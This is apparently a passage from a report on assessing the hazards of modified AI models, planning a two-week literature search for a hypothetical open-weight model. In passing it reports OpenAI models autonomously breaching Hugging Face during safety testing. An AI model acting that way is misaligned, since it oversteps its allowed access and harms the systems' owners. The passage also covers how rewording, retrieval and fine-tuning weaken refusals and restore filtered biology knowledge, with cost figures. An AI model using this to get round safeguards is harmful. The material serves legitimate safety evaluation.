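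Python clearly improved Sonnet's answers about sequences, where the model did slightly better than human experts, but had no clear effect on its answers about cloning. With Python, o1 improved significantly on sequences, where it approached expert level, and only marginally on cloning.

The difference makes sense, since programs are good at counting and matching letters, while a cloning procedure requires judgement about the order of steps. But the cloning result is also less certain because it rests on only 33 questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 33 questions and about 2 with 600, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement in cloning.

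Repeating the questions improved o1's cloning results more than adding Python did. When the American institute asked each cloning question 20 times, with tools, and took the most common answer, o1 matched the human experts. A reviewer who read only that Python made little difference might wrongly conclude that o1 was weak at cloning.

Scores generally fell when the institute removed the answer options from five types of sequence question and asked for a number or a name instead. Some of the score on the multiple-choice version may therefore reflect elimination of unlikely options. However, many of o1's wrong answers without the options were off by one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

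Both pilots needed a lot of repair work. The American institute read through logs of trial runs, found common errors in how the models used Python, and adjusted the set-up to address them. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Without these repairs, the scores with tools would probably have been lower, and the tools might have looked useless. A model can do worse with a tool than without it if it makes mistakes using the tool. A published finding of no improvement is therefore weak evidence that a tool does not help, unless the researchers checked that the model could operate it properly.

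The institutes' effort was still modest. The report on the o1 pilot calls the tools "fairly basic" and suggests that web search, access to scientific literature and software tailored to the questions could raise the scores. Real users have more time to experiment than the institutes had.

### Do refusals carry over?

A study of this question has to give the same model the same harmful requests with and without the addition, and judge the answers the same way. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) concerns this comparison for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and its title gives its conclusion. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. A low refusal rate on a test for agents doesn't show that the tools caused the compliance, because the model might have complied in an ordinary chat too. Results from 2024 are also poor evidence about current models, because developers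 have had time to train them on agent tasks.

There are good reasons to expect retrieval and scaffolds to weaken safeguards somewhat. NIST observes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to the prompt. Retrieval adds text to the prompt, and a scaffold may reword the task at every step, even when nobody is trying to get around a safeguard. Retrieval can also defeat a safeguard that relies on the model lacking dangerous information, since the filtered models described earlier could use such information once it was in the prompt.

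Refusals sometimes work inside an agent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a protein-design test in which the model had to find structures, generate sequences and check the designs. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or outperformed every other model on each task it attempted, but refused the highest-level planning steps. These refusals give less protection if the user can get the plan elsewhere, such as from a textbook or a model with weaker safeguards.

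An agent may get a low score because it refuses tasks rather than because it can't do them, as with gpt-oss's score of 0 on biology questions. Evaluators should therefore count refusals and failed attempts separately.

Researchers also need to test harmless documents of about the same length to isolate the effect of retrieval. If refusals fall with those documents too, the longer prompt is probably responsible. If refusals fall only with relevant documents, the information in them matters more than the prompt's length, and restricting what the system can retrieve might help.

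### Why a list of tools ages quickly

Davidson and colleagues wrote their 2023 survey while the scaffolds it covered were already replacing one another. AutoGPT, which prompted GPT-4 to set itself sub-tasks and work through them, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. Before the end of the year, LATS had outperformed several earlier agents. Someone who tested a model on ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026 with only the Standard harness would have missed the effect that OpenAI described a month later.

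Models can now also build some of their own tools. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote code to check its predictions against what happened. A list of the tools the tester supplied would not include any of these programs.

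SecureBio also tested whether agents could reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions achieved, on average, 82% of the originals' published performance. Withholding a specialised tool from a capable agent may therefore offer less protection than it once did, at least where the paper is public and the agent has enough computing power. The average doesn't show which tools GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced well, and the 18% shortfall could matter a great deal for a demanding task.

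A model may have access to a tool but be unable to use it, so RAND designed a two-part test. The first part tests whether language models can choose a suitable biological tool for a given job. The second tests whether agents can find their way around a tool's code, recognise what information it needs and carry out basic operations. A new model might pass where an older one failed, so a tool that reviewers dismissed last year as too difficult can become relevant even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

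Recording what a tool lets the system do is more practical than relying on its name, because functions such as searching documents, running code, keeping a long memory, operating equipment and delegating to other agents outlast particular products. The reviewer can then look for the best current example of each function. This would also help a company meet the Code's requirement to match the tools already in use with similar models, since those tools change between releases.

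Downstream developers can't always make up for what the original developer failed to foresee because, as Williams and colleagues point out, they may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks in what they have built. NIST suggests that evaluators forecast how much a model's performance might rise after release as tools and scaffolds improve, and allow for this when they interpret their results. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how hard that forecast can be, since one change in memory handling raised them by anywhere from 36 to 80 points.

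### From a better score to real harm

Suppose a harmful project has three stages, and a novice working alone has a 50%, 20% and 2% chance of completing them. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole project is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.2%. An agent with tools that made the first stage certain would double this to 0.4%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points, while a test of the first stage alone would show a gain of 50 points.

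A doubling could still matter if the harm were catastrophic. But the novice's chance with the agent should be compared with their chance using other resources. If free software already gave them a 90% chance at the first stage, their overall chance without the agent would be 0.36%, and the agent would add only 0.04 percentage points. NIST also notes that existing tools may serve a bad actor better than a general-purpose model, and that many harms require equipment, materials or a means of distribution that a model can't supply.

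A reviewer can also underestimate the effect of tools. If tools raised the chance of success at the third stage from 2% to 10%, the overall chance would rise fivefold, though the test score might rise by only 8 points. The reviewer needs to know which stage a test represents and how difficult that stage is for the people in the scenario.

NIST considers studies of human performance generally more reliable than tests of a model alone. These "uplift studies" compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the most thorough ones have both groups do real laboratory work. They are expensive, and researchers have to substitute a harmless task when the real one would involve dangerous materials. Both pilots instead used questions about ordinary biology, most of which have legitimate uses. In the report on o1, the American institute acknowledged that without better tests or laboratory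 studies, it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk.

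## How should the search be designed, run and checked?

A small team can do a useful search in about two weeks if it fixes the question in advance, looks in several kinds of source and estimates how much it has missed. There appears to be no published procedure for finding hazardous transformations, so the team has to borrow one. The most developed methods come from systematic reviews, which are studies that try to find and assess all the research on a question according to a written plan. Medical researchers have relied on these reviews for decades, and software engineers have adapted them.

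Suppose a company plans to release a language model called Larkspur in eight weeks. Larkspur has 30 billion parameters, which anyone will be able to download. It writes text and code and can call tools. Its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests and filtered documents about dangerous biology out of its training data. They also plan to publish a 4-bit copy. A team of three has to find the known transformations, decide which ones matter for Larkspur and test those.

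Eight weeks contain 40 working days, and the EU Code's 20-day testing period takes up half of them.

| Working days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write the question, collect papers the team already knows, draft the search |
| 3–4 | Get an outsider to check the search, correct it, run it in every source |
| 5–9 | Read the results and follow citations |
| 10 | Estimate what the search missed |
| 11–15 | Judge which findings apply to Larkspur and plan the tests |
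| 16–35 | Test Larkspur |
| 36–40 | Search again for new papers and decide about the release |

### Writing the question

Medical reviewers usually divide a question into the patients, the treatment, what they compare it with, and the outcome. For an AI model, the matching parts are the type of system, the transformation, the comparison and the hazard. Larkspur's question could be:

*In language models whose users control the weights, how do further training, compression, merging, and added tools or documents change the ability or willingness to help with serious harm, compared with the same model before the change?*

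The search is meant to establish how modifications change hazard, so studies that found no effect also qualify. If the team collected only successful attacks, every attack in its evidence table would look reliable.

Each part of the question also becomes a rule for accepting papers. A paper qualifies if it studied a relevant type of model, made one of the listed changes, and measured ability or willingness before and after. Models of genes and proteins count as relevant because Larkspur's developers filtered its biology data, and some of the best evidence on undoing such filtering comes from those models. A paper that tested only the modified model goes on a separate list of leads. Nobody should reject a paper at this stage because its model was much smaller than Larkspur, since deciding whether the result applies takes more thought than a quick look at an abstract allows.

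Before drafting the search, the team asks colleagues for papers that clearly qualify and looks through recent surveys for more. If it collects 28, for example, it uses eight to develop the search and sets the other 20 aside to test it. If the team chose its search terms with all 28 in view, the search would find them all, and the team would learn nothing about how well the search finds papers the team doesn't know.

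### Choosing the words

Researchers publish findings about hazardous modifications in several fields, each with its own vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues' paper on compressed models that recover forgotten text has "unlearning" and "quantization" in its title, but not "safety". Hong and colleagues described their compression results in terms of "trust", and Wei and colleagues wrote about "biorisk". A search for "AI safety" could miss all three, so the team needs a group of synonyms for each concept.

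| Concept | Words to include |
|---|---|
| Type of system | language model, LLM, foundation model, open-weight, open-source model, chatbot, agent, protein language model, genomic language model |
| Further training | fine-tuning, finetuning, continued pretraining, adapter, LoRA, tampering |
| Compression | quantization, quantisation, low-bit, pruning, sparsity, distillation, KV cache |
| Merging | merging, merged model, model soup, task arithmetic |
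| Tools and documents | tool use, scaffold, harness, retrieval, RAG, agent framework |
| Hazard | safety, alignment, misalignment, refusal, harmful, jailbreak, robustness, trustworthiness, unlearning, dual-use, biosecurity, biorisk, cyber, uplift |

In a database, the team joins the words within a group with OR and the groups with AND, as Cochrane's *Searching for studies* instructs. (Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.) The search for compression might begin like this:

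("language model" OR "language models" OR LLM OR LLMs) AND (quantization OR quantisation OR quantized OR pruning OR sparsity) AND (safety OR refusal OR refusals OR alignment OR unlearning OR harmful)

Each extra group of terms joined with AND removes papers from the results, including some that may be relevant. An abstract about a new compression method may not mention that the method also weakened refusals, because that result is in an appendix, so requiring a hazard word would exclude the paper. Cochrane accepts that complicated topics may require searching for only the population or only the intervention. Relatively few people study merging, so for that topic the team could drop the hazard group and judge relevance by reading. The same search for fine-tuning would return far too many papers, so there the team keeps the hazard group and joins many alternative terms within it with OR to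 find more of the relevant papers.

Cochrane also advises against using the NOT operator. Adding "NOT audio" to exclude papers about speech recognition, for example, might also exclude the study of Kimi-Audio.

Mistakes in searches are very common. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined the searches behind 137 medical reviews. They found at least one error in 92.7% of the searches, and 78.1% had an error that can cause a search to miss relevant papers. The most common error was a missing synonym, in 54.0%, and about half the searches left out variants of a word, such as the plural. The study didn't measure how many relevant papers each review missed as a result. The researchers behind these reviews had reported their searches fully enough for others to repeat, so AI engineers searching for the first time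 are unlikely to do better.

Some errors come from moving a search between databases. An asterisk often means "any ending", so refus* finds both "refusal" and "refuses". Salvador-Oliván and colleagues found that an asterisk inside quotation marks had no effect in PubMed, the main free index of medical papers. Someone who pasted in "language model*" would have missed "language models" and seen no error message.

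### Getting the search checked

Someone who didn't write the search should check it before the team runs it everywhere. The standard checklist is PRESS. McGowan, Sampson and colleagues (2016) updated it in *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* after reviewing the evidence, surveying experienced searchers and holding a meeting of experts. The checker looks at six things: whether the search matches the question, the use of AND and OR, subject headings, the choice of ordinary words, spelling and syntax, and any limits. Karolinska Institutet's *PRESS 2015* gives more detail on what to look for, such as "orphan" lines. A long search often has numbered lines that a final line combines, and an orphan is a line that the final one leaves out by mistake.

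McGowan and colleagues report that structured checks have found errors and led searchers to additional studies. Most of the searchers they surveyed thought the check should come after the search for the first database is ready but before anyone adapts it for the others, so that an error isn't copied into six more searches. Larkspur's team would write its first search for arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers post most of their papers, and send it with the research question to a librarian or a colleague from another project. Half a day should be enough for the check.

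Staff at medical databases label papers with standard subject headings, so a search for the official term can find a paper whose abstract uses an unusual one. arXiv has only broad categories, such as computational linguistics or cryptography and security, and authors choose them. Restricting the search to computational linguistics would miss attacks filed under security. The checker should make sure that the team hasn't used a category as a filter. With no subject headings to check, the checker should spend more time on the synonyms, because arXiv has no standard labels that would find a paper if the team missed the term it uses.

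### Where to search

The choice of database can matter more than the choice of search terms. Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024), part of its handbook for reviewers, describes a review of social interventions that included 69 studies. Searches of databases such as MEDLINE, the usual starting point in medicine, found only four of them. A specialist database on transport supplied about half. Most reviews are less extreme, but a team that looked for biological risks only in computer science sources could miss relevant studies in the same way.

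| Source | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Preprint servers, such as arXiv and bioRxiv | New studies, often months before a journal or conference publishes them |
| Proceedings of machine-learning, linguistics and security conferences | Revised versions, and papers whose authors never posted a preprint |
| Biomedical indexes, such as PubMed and Embase | Tests of medical advice, and models of genes and proteins |
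| Code and model repositories, such as GitHub and Hugging Face | Modifications that people shared without writing a paper |
| Databases of incidents, risks and attacks | Failures outside the laboratory, and techniques grouped by type |
| Websites of AI companies, government institutes and testing organisations | Reports of tests before release |

Gipiškis and colleagues point to three databases of incidents and risks: the AI Risk Repository, a directory of AI risks; AVID, an open database to which anyone can submit a risk; and MITRE ATLAS, which lists attack techniques and countermeasures but covers only security. Entries are often short, so the team should use them to find the original reports and put those in its evidence table.

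Model repositories need a different kind of search. Nobody has modified Larkspur yet, so the team looks up its closest relatives, such as the company's previous model and other models with the same design, and lists the popular copies people have made of each. A modified model's page may state what its maker changed but include no measurements. Such a page shows that somebody has made the modification, but the team has to look elsewhere for evidence of its effect.

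General web searches return more pages than anyone can read. The team can set a limit in advance, such as the first 50 results for each search, and record the limit and the reason for it. *PRISMA-S*, a checklist for reporting searches (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), gives an example of a review that read only the first 20 Google results. It also recommends stating whether the searcher did anything to reduce personalisation, such as using a private browser window, because a search engine may rank results differently for different people.

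Finally, the team should write to the most active researchers and ask about unpublished results, including failed attempts to break safeguards. According to Rethlefsen and colleagues, much of the research presented at conferences never reaches the published literature, particularly if the results were negative.

### Recording what the team did

The 16 items in PRISMA-S cover what a reader needs to repeat a search, including the name of each database and the platform used to reach it, every search copied exactly as run, the dates, any limits, the number of records from each source, and the method of removing duplicates. PRISMA-S is a reporting standard, so a bad search can fully meet it. Even careful teams find it hard to satisfy. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian among the authors included a reproducible search.

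Larkspur's team keeps the exact searches in one file and a running count in another. After day 4, the count might look like this.

| Source | Records found | New records after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Conference proceedings | 1,800 | 1,050 |
| Biomedical indexes | 900 | 650 |
| Repositories, incident databases and websites | 800 | 600 |
| Total | 6,400 | 5,200 |

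Reading 5,200 titles and abstracts at 30 seconds each takes about 43 hours. If the team discards 5,000 of them, reading the remaining 200 more closely, at ten minutes each, takes another 33 hours. The total is nearly ten days of work for one person. Three people can fit it into days 5 to 9, with some time left for following citations.

Every discarded record gets a short reason, such as "no modification" or "no measurement before the change". A full sentence is better for the 200 that somebody read closely. This takes little time and produces a record of exclusions, which the EU Code doesn't explicitly require.

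The evidence table and the log will bring together scattered descriptions of how to make models more dangerous. The team should therefore record what each study changed, what it measured and what it cost, but leave out the training examples and settings, and limit access to the files.

### Following citations

A keyword search misses papers that use terms the team didn't think of, but following citations can find them. Wohlin's *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies* describes a method that begins with a small start set of papers that definitely qualify. The searcher goes through the papers they cite (backward) and the papers that cite them (forward), adds any that qualify, and repeats this with the new ones until a round adds nothing. Wohlin cites an earlier review whose database search missed a paper about "cross-continent" software development because nobody had thought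 of that phrase, though citations led directly to the paper.

To test the method, Wohlin repeated a published review about estimating the effort of software projects.

| Stage | Papers considered | Papers added |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the start set | 13 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 223 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 33 | 0 |
| Total | 294 | 11 |

The number of new papers should fall quickly, as it did here. If it doesn't, Wohlin suggests a new search with different words, because the first one may have missed a whole group of papers. Wohlin also warns against rejecting papers too quickly by title. A stricter reader would have lost five of the 11. The test is encouraging but small, and it wasn't blind, because Wohlin had read the original review six to twelve months earlier.

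Following citations fails when two groups of researchers don't cite each other. If the team starts from papers on fine-tuning attacks, it might never reach the work on genome models. Napoleão, Steinmacher and Gerosa stress that success depends heavily on how much the starting papers vary in author, year and place of publication. The eight starting papers for Larkspur should therefore include at least one on each type of transformation and one from biology, by different research groups.

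Citation searching also introduces a bias. Cochrane notes that researchers may prefer to cite studies with positive results, and recommends forward searching only as an addition to other methods. A dramatic attack may be cited far more often than a careful study that failed to reproduce it.

### Adjusting for preprints

Cochrane requires reviewers to rerun any search that is more than 12 months old at publication, and prefers that they rerun any that is more than six months old. Both intervals are too long for an AI model. Larkspur's first search will be seven weeks old on release day, and someone could post a new attack in that time. The team should set up automatic weekly alerts on day 4 and repeat the whole search on day 36. The repeat search should select records by the date they entered the database, because a paper dated May might not appear there until September, and a search limited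 to recent publication dates would miss it.

Recent papers also have few citations, so forward searching seldom finds them. If the start set includes two or three papers from the last couple of months, the team can use their reference lists to find other recent work, though only word searches and alerts will find the very latest papers.

The vocabulary changes quickly. A search written in 2024 could not have included "emergent misalignment", a term from 2025. During the first days of reading, the team should add any unfamiliar terms to the search and record the date of each change.

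Authors often revise preprints, sometimes changing the title or the results. If software removes the conference version as a duplicate, the team may be left with out-of-date figures. It is safer to link the versions, use the latest and record its date. Model pages can disappear, so the team should save a copy of each page's text when it first reads it.

A date limit needs a good reason. Starting the search at 2020 is easy to defend because hardly anyone was modifying large language models before then, but searching only the past year would miss the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, which people still use as a baseline.

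### Can AI do the searching and reading?

AI tools are useful for suggesting search terms and finding extra papers, but the published tests don't justify relying on them alone. JBI, which issues guidance on evidence reviews, considers chatbots useful for suggesting synonyms and a few starting papers, but it also cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which complete searches written by ChatGPT found a smaller share of the relevant papers. Current models may write better searches, and the same outside check will catch errors whether or not they do.

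*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025) tested Elicit, a tool that finds and reads papers in response to a question, against four finished reviews. For each review, Elicit found qualifying studies that the reviewers had missed, but the study concluded that Elicit might not be ready to replace traditional searching. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* (2026), which used Elicit for its own search, cites the comparison as showing that the tool missed many relevant records. For Larkspur, the team could run such a tool on day 1 to collect starting papers and again on day 9 to look for papers the other searches missed.

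More researchers have tested AI for screening, which means deciding from titles and abstracts which papers to keep. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) compared three models' decisions with human decisions on five health reviews of 485 to 3,966 records each. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) tested two models on a hand-labelled sample. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026) used GPT-4o in a review of treatments for a rare bone disease, and *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* (2026) combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a human check.

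| Subject | Model | Share of relevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Five health reviews | Llama 3.1 | 90–100% |
| Five health reviews | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% |
| Five health reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% |
| Emergency departments | Llama 4 Scout | 80% |
| Emergency departments | Llama 3.3 | 67.5% |
| Bone disease | GPT-4o | 100% (13 of 13) |
| Failed clinical trials | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human | 100% |

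A perfect score on 13 papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that keeps only 79% of relevant papers on average would still keep all 13 about one time in 20. GPT-4o also had instructions to keep anything marked "maybe", and it kept 96 papers that the human reviewers did not want. This trade-off is right for a safety search, since an unnecessary paper wastes ten minutes and a missed one could leave a dangerous modification untested.

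In the five health reviews, Llama 3.1 reduced the number of records for people to read by 62% to 97%. The same reduction would leave between about 150 and 2,000 of Larkspur's 5,200 records. Screening could also lose many relevant papers. If the records contain 40 relevant papers, a model that keeps 90% of them discards four, and one that keeps 67.5% discards 13. These losses add to those from the search. If the search finds 85% of relevant papers and screening keeps 90% of those, 76.5% remain.

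All these tests come from medicine, and there appears to be no comparable test on AI safety research. Larkspur's search could do worse than these figures because medical abstracts tend to put the patients, treatment and result in predictable places, while an AI paper may mention a loss of refusals only in an appendix, and a model page has no abstract. The search could also do better, because current language models may understand writing about language models particularly well, and most of the models in the table are at least one generation old.

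The team can run its own test of the screening model. If the search retrieves 17 of the 20 papers the team set aside, the team can check how many of those 17 the model keeps. Labelling a random sample of records by hand would be much less efficient, because 500 of the 5,200 records would include only about four relevant papers, too few for a reliable estimate.

A model can also work alongside human reviewers. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) evaluated GPT-5 in this role in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, with two people judging the same papers independently. For Larkspur, one person and a model could each read every record, and a second person could settle disagreements. The log should include the model's name and version, its instructions, the date and the number of records it processed. If a model refuses to process an abstract because it mentions weapons, the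 team should mark that record as unread, since counting the refusal as a "no" would remove the papers the team is looking for. The team should also check how much text a tool could access. In the mental health review, Elicit lacked the full text of ten of the 20 papers it had put forward for closer screening.

### How many of the known papers did the search find?

Nobody can measure recall directly, because that would require a complete list of relevant papers. The 20 papers that Larkspur's team set aside provide an estimate. If the database search finds 17 of them, its relative recall is

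17 / 20 = 85%

With only 20 papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The estimate is probably also too high, because papers that colleagues already know tend to be well cited and use familiar words, which makes them easier to find.

If two of the three missing papers use "sparsification" where the search has "pruning" and "sparsity", the team should add that word and run the search again. The new search might find 19 of the 20 papers, but 95% would not be a fair estimate of its recall, because the team would have adjusted the search to fit the test.

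### How much do two searches overlap?

Two separate searches can give an estimate of how many papers both of them missed. Suppose the database search finds 40 relevant papers and following citations finds 30, with 24 found by both. (These counts leave out the eight starting papers, which neither search had to discover.) The database search found 24 of the 30 papers in the citation search, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all relevant papers, then its 40 papers are 80% of the total, and the total is

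40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different papers. This suggests that about four are still missing and that the combined recall is 92%.

The calculation assumes that papers missed by one search are no more likely than other papers to be missed by the second. But an obscure paper with unusual wording and few citations is hard to find by either method. Suppose there are 20 more such papers that neither search could reach. The three counts would stay the same, so the team would still calculate 92% recall, but the true recall would be 46 out of 70, or 66%. The estimate of 50 is therefore best treated as a minimum.

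The more the two searches have in common, the less useful the check becomes. Two keyword searches by the same person would miss the same synonyms. Elicit draws on Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, so comparing it with a direct search of Semantic Scholar would reveal little about papers that the index lacks. The citation search should start from the original eight papers rather than from the database search results.

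### What is in the discarded pile?

The person or model screening the records can also discard relevant papers by mistake. To check for this, the team draws 300 of the 5,000 discarded records at random, and someone who didn't discard them reads them again. At 30 seconds each, this takes two and a half hours.

Finding no relevant papers among the 300 would seem reassuring, but they are only 6% of the pile. Each relevant paper in the pile has a 94% chance of being left out of the sample. If the pile contained 50 relevant papers, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be

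0.94^50 ≈ 0.05

Even if the sample contains no relevant papers, the screening could therefore have missed up to roughly 50 (at 95% confidence), more than the 46 that the searches found. The real number is probably much lower. To bring the upper limit down to ten, the team would have to read about 1,300 discarded records, which would take around 11 hours. That seems worth doing if a model did the screening alone, but less urgent if two people had already read every record.

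If the sample does contain one relevant paper, the best estimate for the whole pile is about 17 relevant papers (5,000 / 300). The team should then find out why somebody discarded that paper and recheck every record excluded for the same reason, which is much quicker if the log includes those reasons.

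## When does a published result apply to a new model?

A published result probably applies to a new model if that model has the weakness behind the result. Having the same developer or a similar size as the model originally tested helps, but having the same kind of safeguard usually matters more. Even when the two models match poorly, the reviewer can use the result to decide what to test and to estimate how widely the outcome might vary.

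Reviewers have to rank results because they can't test everything. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from both the pace of AI development and the soaring cost of computing. On day 11, Larkspur's team has 54 papers (46 from its two searches and the eight it started with) and will have 20 working days for testing. The team first groups the findings by transformation, since one paper may cover several transformations and several papers may cover the same one. The 54 papers might produce an evidence table with about 20 rows.

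### How closely do the models match?

For each row, the team notes how the studied models differ from Larkspur in family, size, training, safeguards and access, and whether each difference would change the result.

Model size matters for some transformations and hardly at all for others. In the research on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code had a consistent effect only on open-weight models several times larger than Larkspur, while training on reckless medical advice strongly affected a model almost the same size as Larkspur. The two kinds of training data therefore need separate rows. Cost also rises with size. If restoring filtered biology knowledge costs about $50 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same training would cost about $220 for Larkspur.

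A published result can fail to apply at all to a model with different safeguards. For example, compression can bring back text that a model was trained to forget. Larkspur's developers instead filtered the dangerous material out before training, so that result does not apply to Larkspur.

A published result can understate or overstate what is possible with a new model, depending on the access the researchers had. An experiment run through a company's fine-tuning service may understate what someone could do with downloaded weights, because the company can screen the training data. A result that relies on one company's private software may be impossible to reproduce on another company's model.

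### What did the study compare and measure?

The team's search rules already require that a study measured the same model before the change. The table should also record whether the study compared the changed model with one that had harmless training of the same kind.

Studies more often lack a comparison with what people could do without the model. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, calls one MIT study "a cautionary tale" because it didn't compare an open-weight model with closed models or with an ordinary web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, checked seven studies of possible misuse for six things:

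1. a specific threat and attacker
2. the risk that exists without open-weight models
3. the defences that exist already
4. evidence that the models add to the risk
5. how easily society could defend against the added risk
6. the study's uncertainties and assumptions

Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that these analyses may still be correct, but they are insufficient to show that open-weight models increase the risk. Their paper marks each item as complete, partial or absent and gives no total. Larkspur's team could use the same layout, because a total would hide which item was missing.

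Another column shows whether the study measured willingness, as Qi and colleagues mostly did, or ability, as the tests on filtered protein models did.

Tests of ability also differ in how closely they resemble real misuse. NIST suggests safe substitutes, such as making a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. It considers tests only distantly related to the real misuse suitable only when a large error is acceptable. Failure at one necessary step can be strong evidence that a model would fail at the whole task.

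Finally, the team records how many independent groups have reproduced each result, counting five papers from one laboratory as one group. Defences need more confirmation than attacks. One successful attack proves that the attack is possible on that model, but a defence that survived its inventors' attacks may fail against someone else's, as happened with TAR. Developers' claims about their own models also need outside confirmation. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, points out that such self-assessments lack standardization and independent verification.

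### Predicting from a better-studied model

NIST's Practice 1.1 recommends forecasting a new model's abilities from "proxy models", models already in use that may have similar capabilities. Developers should prefer proxies that many people have used and studied, and collect evidence about their actual misuse, their usefulness for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards have worked. Developers should also look at less similar models because, for example, a risk already posed by a weaker model is a good reason to test the new one for it.

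Developers should then document which proxies they used and how they expect the new model to differ. According to NIST, the uncertainty depends on the size of those differences, their likely effect on capabilities, and the quality of the proxies' evaluations. Even a developer with full access to a model may be unsure what it can do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still determining whether the model needed them.

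NIST gives no formula for widening the uncertainty, but the spread of earlier results is a reasonable starting point. Suppose that one modification raised the scores of four similar models by 5, 12, 20 and 31 points. The average is 17 and the standard deviation is 11.2. If the gains are roughly normally distributed and Larkspur is a typical member of the same group, the 95% range for its gain is

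17 ± 3.18 × 11.2 × √(1 + 1/4), or about −23 to 57

where 3.18 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. Four results are weak evidence about a fifth model, even before the team allows for the ways Larkspur differs from the others. If a gain of 40 points would make Larkspur dangerous, the team can't rule it out from the literature and should test it. NIST similarly recommends more frequent testing and additional safeguards when an uncertain forecast includes a level that would require stronger protection.

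### Does a lower score mean manageable risk?

NIST illustrates the method with two models. Researchers found in laboratory studies that model A gives people "sufficient uplift" for making a virus. Model B scores significantly lower than A on written questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison alone. Let *s* be a model's score, *u* the uplift it gives, and τ the lowest level of uplift that the developer considers unacceptable. If uplift rises with the score, then

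*s*(B) < *s*(A) implies *u*(B) < *u*(A)

But if "sufficient" means enough to be dangerous, *u*(A) is at or above τ, and B could give less uplift than A and still be dangerous. The developer therefore also needs a model C that researchers have studied just as carefully and found to be below τ. Suppose A scores 70 and C scores 40. A score of 35 for B would support concluding that its risk is manageable, but a score of 55 would not settle whether it is. NIST says elsewhere in the draft that developers should combine relative scores with other evidence about the proxy's potential for misuse.

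A later modification can also break the inference. Suppose Larkspur scores 35 as released, partly because its developers filtered its biology data. Fine-tuning on the missing subjects might raise its score to 60, although the same training might barely change C, which learned those subjects the first time. The comparison with C is safe only if

*s*(*T*(Larkspur)) ≤ *s*(C), for every *T* in *K*(*b*, *a*)

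where *K*(*b*, *a*) is, as before, the set of known transformations within the attacker's budget and access. Even this condition assumes that the score still tracks uplift after the modification. Connecting a model to laboratory equipment could make it much more useful without changing its answers to written questions.

### What is marginal risk?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. For a particular attacker and harm, it is

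*P*(harm with the model) − *P*(harm with the baseline tools)

The baseline might be a search engine, the developer's previous model or the best model anyone can download. NIST's Practice 1.3 recommends measuring the added risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing models.

The main argument for this approach is that a model's output can look alarming without giving anyone a new ability. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open-weight models can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet. They cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to information for a biological attack compared with the internet. Those results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

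Kapoor and colleagues used this method in 2024 and judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. Fine-tuned image models had made it much easier for people without technical skills to produce such images of specific victims. The judgement about software vulnerabilities needs reassessing, since Axios reports that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. Those models weren't open-weight, so the breach doesn't directly refute the earlier finding, but it shows that judgements about cyber risk can quickly become outdated.

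Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating an absolute probability. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that when an AI system would replace an existing process, the correct answers needed to evaluate either one separately are often unavailable, so comparing the two can be more practical.

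### The problem of a rising baseline

If the baseline is the best model already available, it rises with every release. Let *R*₀ be the original level of risk and *R*ₙ the level after *n* releases. Then

*R*ₙ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁)

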